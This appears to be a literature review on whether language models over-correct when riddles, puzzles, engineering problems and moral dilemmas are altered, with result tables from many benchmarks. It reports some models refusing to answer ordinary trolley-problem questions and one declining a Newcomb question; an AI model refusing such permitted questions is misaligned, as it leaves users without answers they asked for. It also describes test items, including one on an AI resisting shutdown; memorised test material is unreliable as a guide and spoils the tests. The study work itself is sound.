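Language models do see tricks that are not there, especially in riddles, but most likely because they have memorized the riddle's famous answer. Recent models rarely reject a sound problem when given no hint that anything is wrong. Warnings help models catch many more real flaws, but also lead some models to reject sound problems.

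The evidence comes from studies of riddles, school-level puzzles, engineering problems and everyday errands. None of these studies edited a famous case in a way that left its conclusion unchanged, so they are only indirect evidence about over-correction.

### Riddles with the trick removed

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, three doors lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third door is safest, because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the first door leads to an empty room and the lion has gone only three days without food, so the first door is safest.

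The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, without extended reasoning. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

The models differed widely. The last column of the table shows how many of the real riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

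| Model | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Real riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
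| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

A grading model also labelled each answer as literal or inventive, where an inventive answer relies on something like a pun or a hidden meaning. Inventive answers made up 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles. On the real riddles, 57.6% of people's errors came from reading the riddle too literally.

The comparison between people and models is fairer on the altered riddles than on the real ones. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had memorized many of them.

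#### Ambiguous answers

The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per item, but some items had several valid ones. For example, three girls sharing an umbrella might stay dry because it isn't raining or because the umbrella is large. The trick answer also sometimes remains possible after the edit. If a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, his horse could still be called Sunday, although nothing requires it.

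The percentages above count these alternatives as correct. Under the original, stricter scoring, people scored 36.7% on the real riddles and 77.4% on the altered ones, and the models still did much worse on the altered riddles. So the main result doesn't depend on the scoring rule, though the rule does affect whether some individual answers count as errors.

#### Suspicion or memory?

The simpler explanation for these results is that models repeat memorised answers, and the memorisation check favours it over the idea that they expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle. An increase of one standard deviation in how well a model could recite a riddle was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. A general expectation of tricks would not obviously depend on how well the model knew that particular riddle.

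Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones. Some inventive errors may be new tricks that the model made up rather than recited answers. The "inventive" label covers both, so the 90.8% figure doesn't show how common each was.

The test can't isolate over-correction, because each edit changes the intended answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score on the altered riddles could come from careful reading or from a habit of giving any altered riddle the plainest answer. Testing an edit that leaves the answer unchanged, such as the cowboy's new hat, could help distinguish between these explanations.

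### An instruction to read literally

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction on both altered and unaltered problems, which makes its drawbacks visible. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, includes 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the model must work out when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

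The models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored on average 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Every altered problem needed a completely different solution, so the drop is evidence of recall errors.

The researchers wondered whether the models were treating the alterations as typing errors and answering the question the user had probably meant to ask. They therefore added an instruction that assured the model the problems were correct and asked it to follow their literal meaning, but did not warn it about tricks.

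| Model | Unaltered problems: before → after | Altered problems: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.08 → 86.21 | 29.87 → 41.01 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.89 → 78.99 | 26.59 → 37.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.34 → 72.41 | 26.83 → 35.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.67 → 61.77 | 21.39 → 27.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.90 → 44.43 | 20.89 → 31.89 |

On average across all the models, the instruction raised scores on altered problems by about 5 points and lowered scores on unaltered ones by 3.24 points. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the average loss is about 1.6 points. The instruction helped o1 and Gemini almost equally on altered problems, but on unaltered ones Gemini lost 37 points and o1 lost none. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, Gemini's overall score would fall from 51% to 38%. On a test with only altered problems, its score would rise by 11 points.

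Yan and colleagues read the answers and found that models often became too strict about wording. For instance, a model asked whether a game was fair might question the definition of "fairness" and refuse to give a definite answer. This resembles over-correction, but no fact in the problem had changed, so apart from random variation, the difference in answers must have come from the instruction. Yan and colleagues don't report how many of Gemini's lost answers were of this type.

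The effect also varied between models on the benchmark's 57 pairs of image problems. The instruction did not change the average score on the unaltered images, but GPT-4.5 lost 14 points on them while gaining 23 on the altered ones.

#### Examples that imply a change

The researchers also put other altered problems and their answers in the prompt. With five such examples, nine representative models improved by an average of 10 points on the altered problems. A model could learn from such a prompt to read carefully, or to assume that every problem in this setting has been changed. The main results don't include matching scores for unaltered problems, so they don't show which lesson the models learned.

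GPT-4.5 at first recognised only 13% of the benchmark's problems with no solution as unsolvable, but 58% when the prompt included the literal-reading instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem. An example like that might also lead a model to call solvable problems unsolvable, so these results leave the same question open.

### Sound and impossible engineering problems

The best evidence on false alarms in recent models comes from engineering problems. In late September 2026, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is sound, and the other differs only in one value or assumption that makes the situation impossible.

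In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. A gauge at that end confirms this in the sound version, but in the flawed version it shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm. Two independent methods verified every numerical answer. The model had to end its reply by marking the problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and rejecting a sound problem counted as a false alarm.

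Without a warning, ten of the 14 models rejected none of the 30 sound problems. GPT-5.5 rejected one, Gemini 3.1 Pro three and Gemini 3.8 Flash four. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14, but its objection was always the difficulty of calculating by hand, so there is no sign that it treated the problems as tricks.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems and none of the 30 sound ones. With so few sound problems, their true false-alarm rates could still be as high as 11%.

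Yang and Wang also tested 13 of the models on a task closer to reviewing an argument, using 21 correct worked solutions and 21 copies with one wrong step each. Twelve models found no fault in any correct solution, and GPT-5.5 wrongly faulted two. All but one model detected at least 19 of the 21 planted errors.

These results show that a strong model can look for flaws without inventing them. They don't show how the same model would treat an altered version of a famous case. The researchers generated the problems from new numbers, so there was no familiar original to compare them with and nothing to suggest that one had been changed.

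#### Adding a warning

For nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang also tested a prompt with a warning that the problem might be flawed, a list of the kinds of flaw to check for, and an instruction not to solve a flawed problem. The prompt also replaced the "cannot solve" status with "flawed" and asked for the type of flaw and a reason.

In the table, a joint success means the model solved the sound problem and rejected its flawed twin. Each figure is out of nine.

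| Model | Flawed problems rejected: before → after | Sound problems rejected: before → after | Joint successes: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 → 9 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 → 9 | 0 → 3 | 7 → 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 → 9 | 0 → 2 | 4 → 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 → 9 | 0 → 2 | 7 → 4 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 9 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |

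Every model that had missed a flaw caught more flaws with the warning, but five models also raised more false alarms. GPT-5.5 could not catch more, because it already rejected all nine flawed problems. It lost three joint successes, and its two false alarms can explain at most two of those losses. In at least one other case, it must have tried to solve the sound problem and got it wrong.

Nine pairs are too few for firm conclusions about any one model. Two false alarms out of nine are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 55%. Rejection also varies from run to run. Without a warning, Claude Opus 5 rejected three of these flawed problems in its first run, six in the next and all nine in another, so chance may explain part of its improvement.

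The researchers also tried the warning on 20 pairs of simpler problems with 13 of the models. With the warning, the models rejected flawed problems 239 times out of 260, up from 143. False alarms rose from none to 12, eight of them from gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.5 raised none this time, but GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol, both strong models, raised one each.

#### Changing only the answer format

Part of the warning's effect came from how models report what they find. In the first runs without a warning, three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject a total of 12 flawed problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 the model then answered a corrected version of the problem and marked it as "solved".

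Fable 5.1 did this with the beam. It pointed out that the gauge reading contradicted the rest of the problem, ignored the reading, and calculated the lift correctly. A program reading only the status would miss the objection, which appears in the full answer.

Yang and Wang therefore tested a format that included the "flawed" status and its request for a defect type and a reason, but not the instruction to check for flaws. They ran this format and the original one on four Anthropic models over the same period. Sonnet 5's results cover only 16 pairs because the researchers reached a usage limit.

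| Model | Flawed problems rejected: before → after | Sound problems solved: before → after | Sound problems rejected: before → after | Joint successes: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 7 |

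The new format raised rejection almost to the maximum in all four models. The increase was statistically significant in all but Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. The format may also have prompted some extra checking. In the first runs, Opus 4.8 did not mention the flaw in most of the problems it missed, but it rejected all 30 with the new format.

The new format may also make models fail on sound problems that they accept. Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer sound problems with the new format, although it rejected none of them. Opus 4.8 solved five fewer and rejected only two. Some of these differences may be chance, but they are a good reason to check whether a model still solves sound problems as well as whether it accepts them.

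An earlier test tried to separate the effects of the warning's two parts, the instruction and the format, on the nine original pairs. Across five Anthropic models, each part alone led to 43 rejections out of 45, compared with 18 for neither and 44 for both. The tests of each part alone ran about a day and a half after the other two, so the results don't show how much each part contributed.

Timing matters because one result failed to replicate. In the first runs, Opus 5 rejected 23 of the 30 flawed problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only seven, which looked like clear progress between versions. When the researchers repeated the test with the original format, Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected nine. They couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model it was serving or whether Opus 5's answers varied a lot. The effect of the answer format doesn't depend on the difference between versions,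 because it comes from comparing runs within the same period.

A test of altered thought experiments could face the same problem. If a Newcomb question lets the model answer "one box", "both boxes" or "the puzzle has been changed", some models may choose the third option when they would otherwise mention the red paint and still take one box. The answer options should therefore stay the same for the original, the edited versions and the paraphrases.

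### Everyday traps without controls

Early in 2026, a question about washing a car became a popular test of language models. The car wash is 50 metres away, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began as a post on the social network Mastodon, which reported that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking.

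Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark of 1,145 tasks around this kind of mistake. In each task, a user asks for help with a plan that can't work, and the request includes distracting numbers. In one, the user wants to carry 300 kg of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. In another, the user plans to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens.

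Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models and avoided the trap in 54.8% of the tasks. The researchers had selected tasks that fooled models during development, so this figure is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

All 1,145 tasks contain a trap, and the benchmark has no matching tasks in which the plan would work. It therefore can't measure false alarms. This matters most for the three prompts that Wu and colleagues tested on two models:

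| Prompt | GLM-5.1: traps avoided | DeepSeek V4 Pro: traps avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check first whether the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| State in one sentence whether the task is feasible, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Warning that the question may contain a hidden premise that is impossible in reality | 47.8% | 34.7% |

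All three prompts helped both models, and the general request to check worked better than the explicit warning. The request might also cause fewer false alarms, because it doesn't suggest that something is probably wrong, but only a test with feasible plans could show whether it does.

Many failures again came after the model had noticed the problem. GLM-5.1 recognised the trap early but went along with the plan in 44% of all tasks. The researchers took replies of this kind from four models and asked the questions again, this time saying that each one was a trap. Each model identified the trap and declined the task in at least 90% of its new replies. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed, but because the prompts again announced a trap, they didn't test whether the models can recognise a question without one.

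*The Model Says Walk* (2026) pairs its car wash question with a possible control, a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near and driving if it is far. For the car wash, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. As the distance grew, their preferences shifted in much the same way for both errands, which suggests that they were responding mainly to distance.

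The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash in all six wordings. But its preference followed the same pattern with distance, so its correct answers are weak evidence that it had worked out why the car was needed. The coffee shop question could also reveal over-correction, because a model that had learned that the popular question is a trick might recommend driving 100 metres for a cup of coffee.

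Graders can build this kind of control into their scoring. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a paper on questions with false premises, scores those questions and ordinary ones on separate scales. An answer earns full marks for clearly identifying a false premise where there is one, and gets the lowest mark for alleging one in an ordinary question. According to the paper's subtitle, weak checking of this kind "degrades general QA performance" (QA is question answering).

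### Better detection or more willingness to object?

A warning can help a model tell sound problems from flawed ones, or it can just make the model more willing to object. The table uses the engineering results to give rough estimates of the first effect, as sensitivity (d′), and the second, as criterion (c). Both are calculated from the models' pooled answers with the log-linear correction. A lower c means the models were more willing to reject a problem. The table also gives results without gpt-oss-120b, because its many refusals distort the totals.

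| Problems and models | d′: before → after warning | c: before → after warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nine harder pairs, all 14 models | 2.1 → 2.6 | 0.7 → −0.2 |
| Nine harder pairs, without gpt-oss-120b | 3.1 → 2.9 | 1.1 → −0.2 |
| Twenty simpler pairs, all 13 models | 3.0 → 3.1 | 1.4 → 0.1 |
| Twenty simpler pairs, without gpt-oss-120b | 3.0 → 3.6 | 1.3 → 0.3 |

The models became much more ready to object in every row. Their ability to tell flawed problems from sound ones changed less, and not always in the same direction. These estimates are rough because pooling hides differences between models and d′ is uncertain when false alarms are so rare. Still, they agree with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that prompts affect a model's readiness to refuse a request more than its ability to recognise an unsafe one.

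Most of these models were too reluctant to reject flawed problems, so the warning corrected a weakness by making them more willing to object. Whether it reduces the total number of mistakes depends on how common flawed problems are.

On the nine harder pairs, the warning raised the rejection rate by about 29 percentage points for flawed problems and 9 points for sound ones. If accepting a flawed problem is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the warning does more good than harm only when more than about 23% of the problems are flawed. On the simpler pairs, that threshold is about 11%. A test in which half the problems are flawed will therefore make a warning look more useful than it would be to a reviewer who sees mostly sound arguments.

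Warnings could be riskier with famous thought experiments. If an engineer warns a model that a problem may be flawed, the model can check it, find nothing wrong and carry on. But if the warning is that Newcomb's problem may have been altered, and the opaque box is now red, the model will find an alteration. It then has to decide whether the change matters, and it will give the wrong answer if it treats any alteration as a flaw. To measure this risk, researchers would have to give models the same inert edits with and without the warning.

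## Do irrelevant details change models' moral and alignment verdicts?

Irrelevant details change some of language models' verdicts on moral dilemmas. The effect is usually small in larger models, and the changes tend to go in both directions or follow the mood of the added text. Over-correction would instead reverse verdicts the model gave with high confidence, and would do so more often than rewording alone does.

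Most of the dilemmas in these studies are also unfamiliar, so the models had no well-known answer to reject. The results therefore mainly show how easily an irrelevant detail changes a model's verdict in general.

### Everyday conflicts with one detail changed

The largest study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), uses posts from *Am I the Asshole?*, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models judged 2,939 posts, choosing from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other side is, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to judge. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edited the posts in 11 ways, one of which was to change a single morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day.

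That edit changed 6.9% of the verdicts. In one post about an inheritance, adding that a conversation took place over breakfast changed the verdicts of at least three of the four models. Inserting an irrelevant sentence changed 8.1% of verdicts, and removing an inessential one changed 7.9%. The table groups these three as surface edits. Perspective edits retell the story in the first or third person without the forum's slang, and persuasion edits add a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The last column shows how often a model's verdicts differed when it was asked about the same unedited post three times.

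| Model | Surface edits | Perspective edits | Persuasion edits | Three repeats not all the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare two different measures when they conclude that surface edits cause little more than noise because 7.5% is below 8.3%. A post counts towards the last column if any of three answers differs from the others. An edited post gets only one answer, which they compare with the majority verdict of the three repeats.

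If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three repeats will fail to match in 27% of cases, but a fourth answer will differ from the majority of the first three in only 12%. Whatever the split between two verdicts, the second rate is between one-third and two-thirds of the first. A fair noise floor for the four models together is therefore roughly 3% to 5.5%, and surface edits changed verdicts about 2 to 5 percentage points more often than that.

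The difference is clearest for GPT-4.1. When asked three times about the same post, it gave differing verdicts on only 3.9% of posts, yet surface edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts. Even if the edits changed its verdict on all of those unstable posts, nearly half of the changes must have come from posts on which it had given the same verdict all three times.

This is still weak evidence of over-correction. The study did not include paraphrases that changed as much text as the edits did, so the extra verdict changes could be reactions to new wording rather than to new facts. Some of the edits may also have changed relevant details. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

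The direction of the changes also points to noise. After surface edits, the models moved from one verdict to another about as often as they moved the opposite way, as they would under random variation. If they had treated edits as tricks and reversed a fixed share of all their verdicts, the most common verdict, that the other side was at fault (55.6% of the originals), would have lost more posts than it gained.

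The edits changed verdicts most often on posts where the model's verdict was not firm. Across all the edits, verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped about 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one side. Every model was also more likely to change its verdict after an edit on posts where its answers varied across repeated runs.

#### Perspective and persuasion

Perspective edits changed 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise can explain, and moved the models towards blaming both sides or neither. However, the researchers also changed the question to suit each version, for example by replacing the forum's labels with plainer ones, and this may account for some of the changed verdicts. On a sample of 100 unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message changed 22.5% of verdicts, three times the rate for surface edits.

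Persuasion edits against the narrator, such as adding that most people say the narrator overreacted, raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. But these edits are not irrelevant details, because what most people say is some evidence about what happened.

The researchers expected lines in which narrators defended themselves to reduce blame, but these lines raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points overall. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The models may have become suspicious of the narrator's honesty, which is reasonable to consider in a personal dispute. That would differ from over-correction,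 in which a model is suspicious of the puzzle itself.

### Unrelated stories and background detail

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, where they put an unrelated short story before each dilemma. They chose 30 stories that were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell), and left out events serious enough to excuse someone from their usual duties. The word "Later" linked each story to the dilemma.

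After an unpleasant story, the small 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 became more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that follows the moral rule. This is the study's headline result, and it comes from that one model on clear-cut dilemmas, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

Most of the drop had little to do with the stories being unpleasant. Scores after unpleasant and neutral stories differed by at most a little over 10 points in any model, so a neutral story alone must have lowered Llama's figure by about 20. The stories averaged 941 characters, while each dilemma was only a sentence and two options, so a small model may have lost track of the question.

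Llama became less likely to follow the rule after every kind of story, including pleasant ones. Over-correction would produce this shift, because an over-correcting model moves away from the obvious answer whatever the added story contains. But confusion would too, since a model that usually gives the right answer will give it less often if it starts guessing.

In the other models, the direction of the change mostly depended on the mood of the story. Unpleasant stories made rule-breaking more likely and judgements of other people harsher, and pleasant stories tended to do the reverse. A model that treated every addition as a trick would react the same way whether the story described a picnic or a bad smell. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, did not significantly change its judgements of other people's behaviour. Pictures had a similar effect in the two models tested with them, but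 the effect never exceeded 1.6 points.

Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context, which did not reliably reduce the effect and increased it in two model families. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect on clear-cut dilemmas without removing it. In one case, the small model Qwen3-4B read a story about an untidy roommate and reasoned that the user might now be in a bad mood, which could influence the decision. It was predicting what a person in that mood would do, and the story is relevant to that prediction.

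#### The same stories with stronger models

Models from 2026 appear much steadier, although the evidence comes from a different measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* takes 1,000 short cases and adds a story from a fixed set of 30, irrelevant details, or an unrelated chat history. Some of the added details would matter morally in another situation but not in the case being judged, so they are probably more likely to mislead a model than a change in the weather.

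The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each case. They then compared the lists made with and without the noise, using a fixed embedding model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Identical lists would score 1. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists from unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Noise often changed how many features a model listed but had much less effect on what those features were about.

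This rules out gross confusion but is a lenient test of stability, because a list only has to resemble the original more than it resembles a list about some other case. The main results include no comparison between two sets of answers to the same unedited case, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.86 and 1 is ordinary variation.

The test also doesn't require models to give a verdict. A model could list the same features with and without an odd detail but still reverse its conclusion because it treated the detail as a trap. This over-correction would not lower its score.

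#### Finding the relevant features

Several of the same researchers had earlier reached a less favourable result with human raters and older models. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and a group of laypeople to analyse 12 published moral scenarios. Other people then compared pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them. These raters placed four of the models above the laypeople at identifying the morally relevant features, and none below.

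The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models scored significantly below the laypeople on the same measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest gap, which implies that raters would prefer the layperson's answer about 59% of the time. But no model differed significantly from the laypeople in forming a clear overall conclusion.

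The models' analysis was weaker on the noisy scenarios, but there was no detectable loss in the quality of their conclusions, the part closest to a verdict. An important limitation is that the noisy scenarios were not edited copies of the clean ones, so they may have been harder for other reasons. The models could also have seen the published scenarios in training. The raters placed professional philosophers no higher than laypeople, which raises some doubt about what they were rewarding.

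Kilov and colleagues point out that readers normally assume everything in a short scenario matters, since writers leave out what doesn't. A model that gives weight to an irrelevant detail may be following this convention. It can make the mistake without recognizing the scenario as an altered version of a famous one.

### Edits that change people's minds too

A steady shift away from the original verdict is not always an error. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built the Contextual MoralChoice dataset from 302 dilemmas in which one of the two options breaks a common moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Edited versions spell out the benefit of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or make the hostages the decision-maker's family.

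They tested 22 models and sampled 60 answers to each version, using three ways of asking and both orders of the options. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The edits made nearly all the models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

This shift is systematic. Models moved by about the same amount however strong their initial preferences were. If the edits had only made the answers more random, the models with the strongest preferences would have moved furthest towards 50%.

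People's verdicts shifted in the same direction as the models'. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, making the victim a family member raised support for breaking the rule by 12 points, describing the suffering raised it by about 11, and spelling out the benefit raised it by 8. The stated benefit had the largest effect on most models. Whether these considerations *should* change the verdict is a question for moral philosophy, but they are clearly more morally relevant than a detail like the colour of a box.

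The models' judgments did not always shift on the same dilemmas as people's. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between its shifts and people's was 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of edit. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was slightly negative when the edit described suffering. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that a model whose average shift is similar in size to people's may not be responding to the same reasons.

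Every edit in the dataset gives a reason to break the rule, and none is irrelevant or gives a reason to keep it. A model that became readier to break rules whenever a dilemma got longer would therefore produce much the same result as one that weighed each new fact. This is a real possibility, because the small Llama model in the study by Shaw and colleagues became readier to break rules after any added story. Testing irrelevant additions of the same length would show how much of the 5 to 15 points depends on the edits' content.

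### Naming a famous problem or describing it

The trolley problem is one of the few famous cases in this research. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path.

An earlier study concluded that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study with four models. The original prompt said that the model knew the trolley problem and asked whether to pull the lever, without describing the problem. One of Himmelreich's variants replaced the name with a full description.

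The table shows how often each model said yes to pulling the lever or pushing the person, out of 100 answers.

| Model | Trolley: named | Trolley: described | Footbridge: named | Footbridge: described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o said "yes" to the named problem 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. In the other 69%, it refused or gave no clear answer, so its jump from 14% to 100% mostly reflects fewer refusals and unclear answers rather than a reversal of its verdict. A researcher who counted everything except "yes" as a rejection of the usual verdict would put GPT-4o's rejection rate at 86% instead of 17%.

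Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the wording "Should I...?", which asks for advice and may trigger safety training. When the question was whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, GPT-4o said yes 99% of the time. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the described version, which replaced only the sentence that named the problem, also removed the refusals.

The trolley results give no sign that a problem's fame makes models more likely to give the unusual answer. Even when the problem was named, three of the four models still answered yes at least 86% of the time. The fourth, GPT-4o, mostly avoided answering.

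The footbridge results are harder to interpret. o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time when the prompt only named the problem, but never when the prompt described it. Refusals may not explain the whole change, though. When o3-mini did answer the named version, it said no 12 times and yes twice, whereas it said yes to the described version 71 times out of 100. The description changes no fact of the dilemma, so either the wording affected the verdict or o3-mini mostly refused when it would otherwise have said yes.

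In the same study, GPT-4o answered yes to the named trolley problem 30% of the time on March 5, 2026 and 14% nine days later, although the prompt and model version were identical. If researchers had tested the original problem on the first date and an inert edit on the second, they could have wrongly attributed a 16-point drop to the edit. Researchers need to test both versions in the same period, preferably alternating between them.

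### Alignment thought experiments

No published study appears to have measured over-correction by making matched, irrelevant edits to a famous alignment thought experiment and counting how often models abandon a correct verdict. The existing evidence consists of benchmarks that test related abilities, one informal trial with an edited Newcomb's problem, and some work on a safety scenario.

#### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

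Cooper and colleagues combine the three benchmarks closest to this subject into the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which covers questions that experiments and proofs can't easily settle, including many about risks from advanced AI. A set of rated arguments called LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and DTBench and a consistency test called ACCoRD make up 20% each. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

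DTBench comes nearest to Newcomb's problem. Its 407 scored questions are about situations where someone has predicted an agent's choice or the agent is dealing with copies of itself. Claude Fable 5 scored 98%. Guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI.

Neither Cooper and colleagues nor Epoch AI describes any of the questions as matched pairs that differ by a single relevant or irrelevant detail. If such pairs exist, a score of 98% means only about eight wrong answers, and so at most about eight failed pairs. That would be reassuring about the decision theory, but less so about famous cases, because most of the questions are original.

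The unscored questions about attitudes could be more useful for this purpose. There is no agreed answer on whether to take one box, but a model's answer should stay the same if the box is red. Researchers could measure how irrelevant edits change a model's answers without deciding which decision theory is right.

#### What consistency checks can show

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers to separate questions are consistent with each other. For example, one instance of a model might estimate the probability that an AI system resists being switched off, while another estimates the probability that it resists *and* succeeds. If the second estimate is higher than the first, at least one must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true probabilities.

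The dataset has almost 14,000 such constraints of 18 types. Models wrote them and an automated process checked them. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers also checked and approved. For every constraint, the tested model gives probabilities or an order of preference. Even the best models are well below perfect consistency.

A model could satisfy consistency constraints like the one about switching off and still over-correct on every altered case. Suppose a model is 90% confident in taking one box when the box is plain and 10% confident when it is red. These answers don't violate the laws of probability, because they concern different situations. They have to match only if the colour is irrelevant, and its irrelevance follows from decision theory rather than from logic.

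A model that always recites the canonical verdict could also be perfectly consistent. When a model fails a constraint, the cause may be random variation between its two answers.

The format would still suit a test of over-correction. A designer could require a model to give the same probability before and after an irrelevant edit. Because the answers are numbers, the test would also detect when an edit lowers the model's confidence without changing its verdict.

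#### Newcomb's problem with a smaller prize

The informal trial from early 2026 did use an edited version of a famous case. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes when the million dollars became $1,001.

DeepSeek's answer is better documented than Gemini's. DeepSeek switched from choosing one box with 70% confidence to choosing both with 95% confidence. This doesn't look like over-correction, because DeepSeek based its answer on a correct calculation of the accuracy at which the evidential verdict changes. Gemini still chose one box, but with much less confidence.

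The trial is too small to estimate how often models change their answers. Only six models answered the follow-up, because Qwen declined to give a "personal" view when the author had to start again. Two switches out of six are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 78%. The direction of the switches is also uninformative, because every model had first chosen one box and could switch only to taking both.

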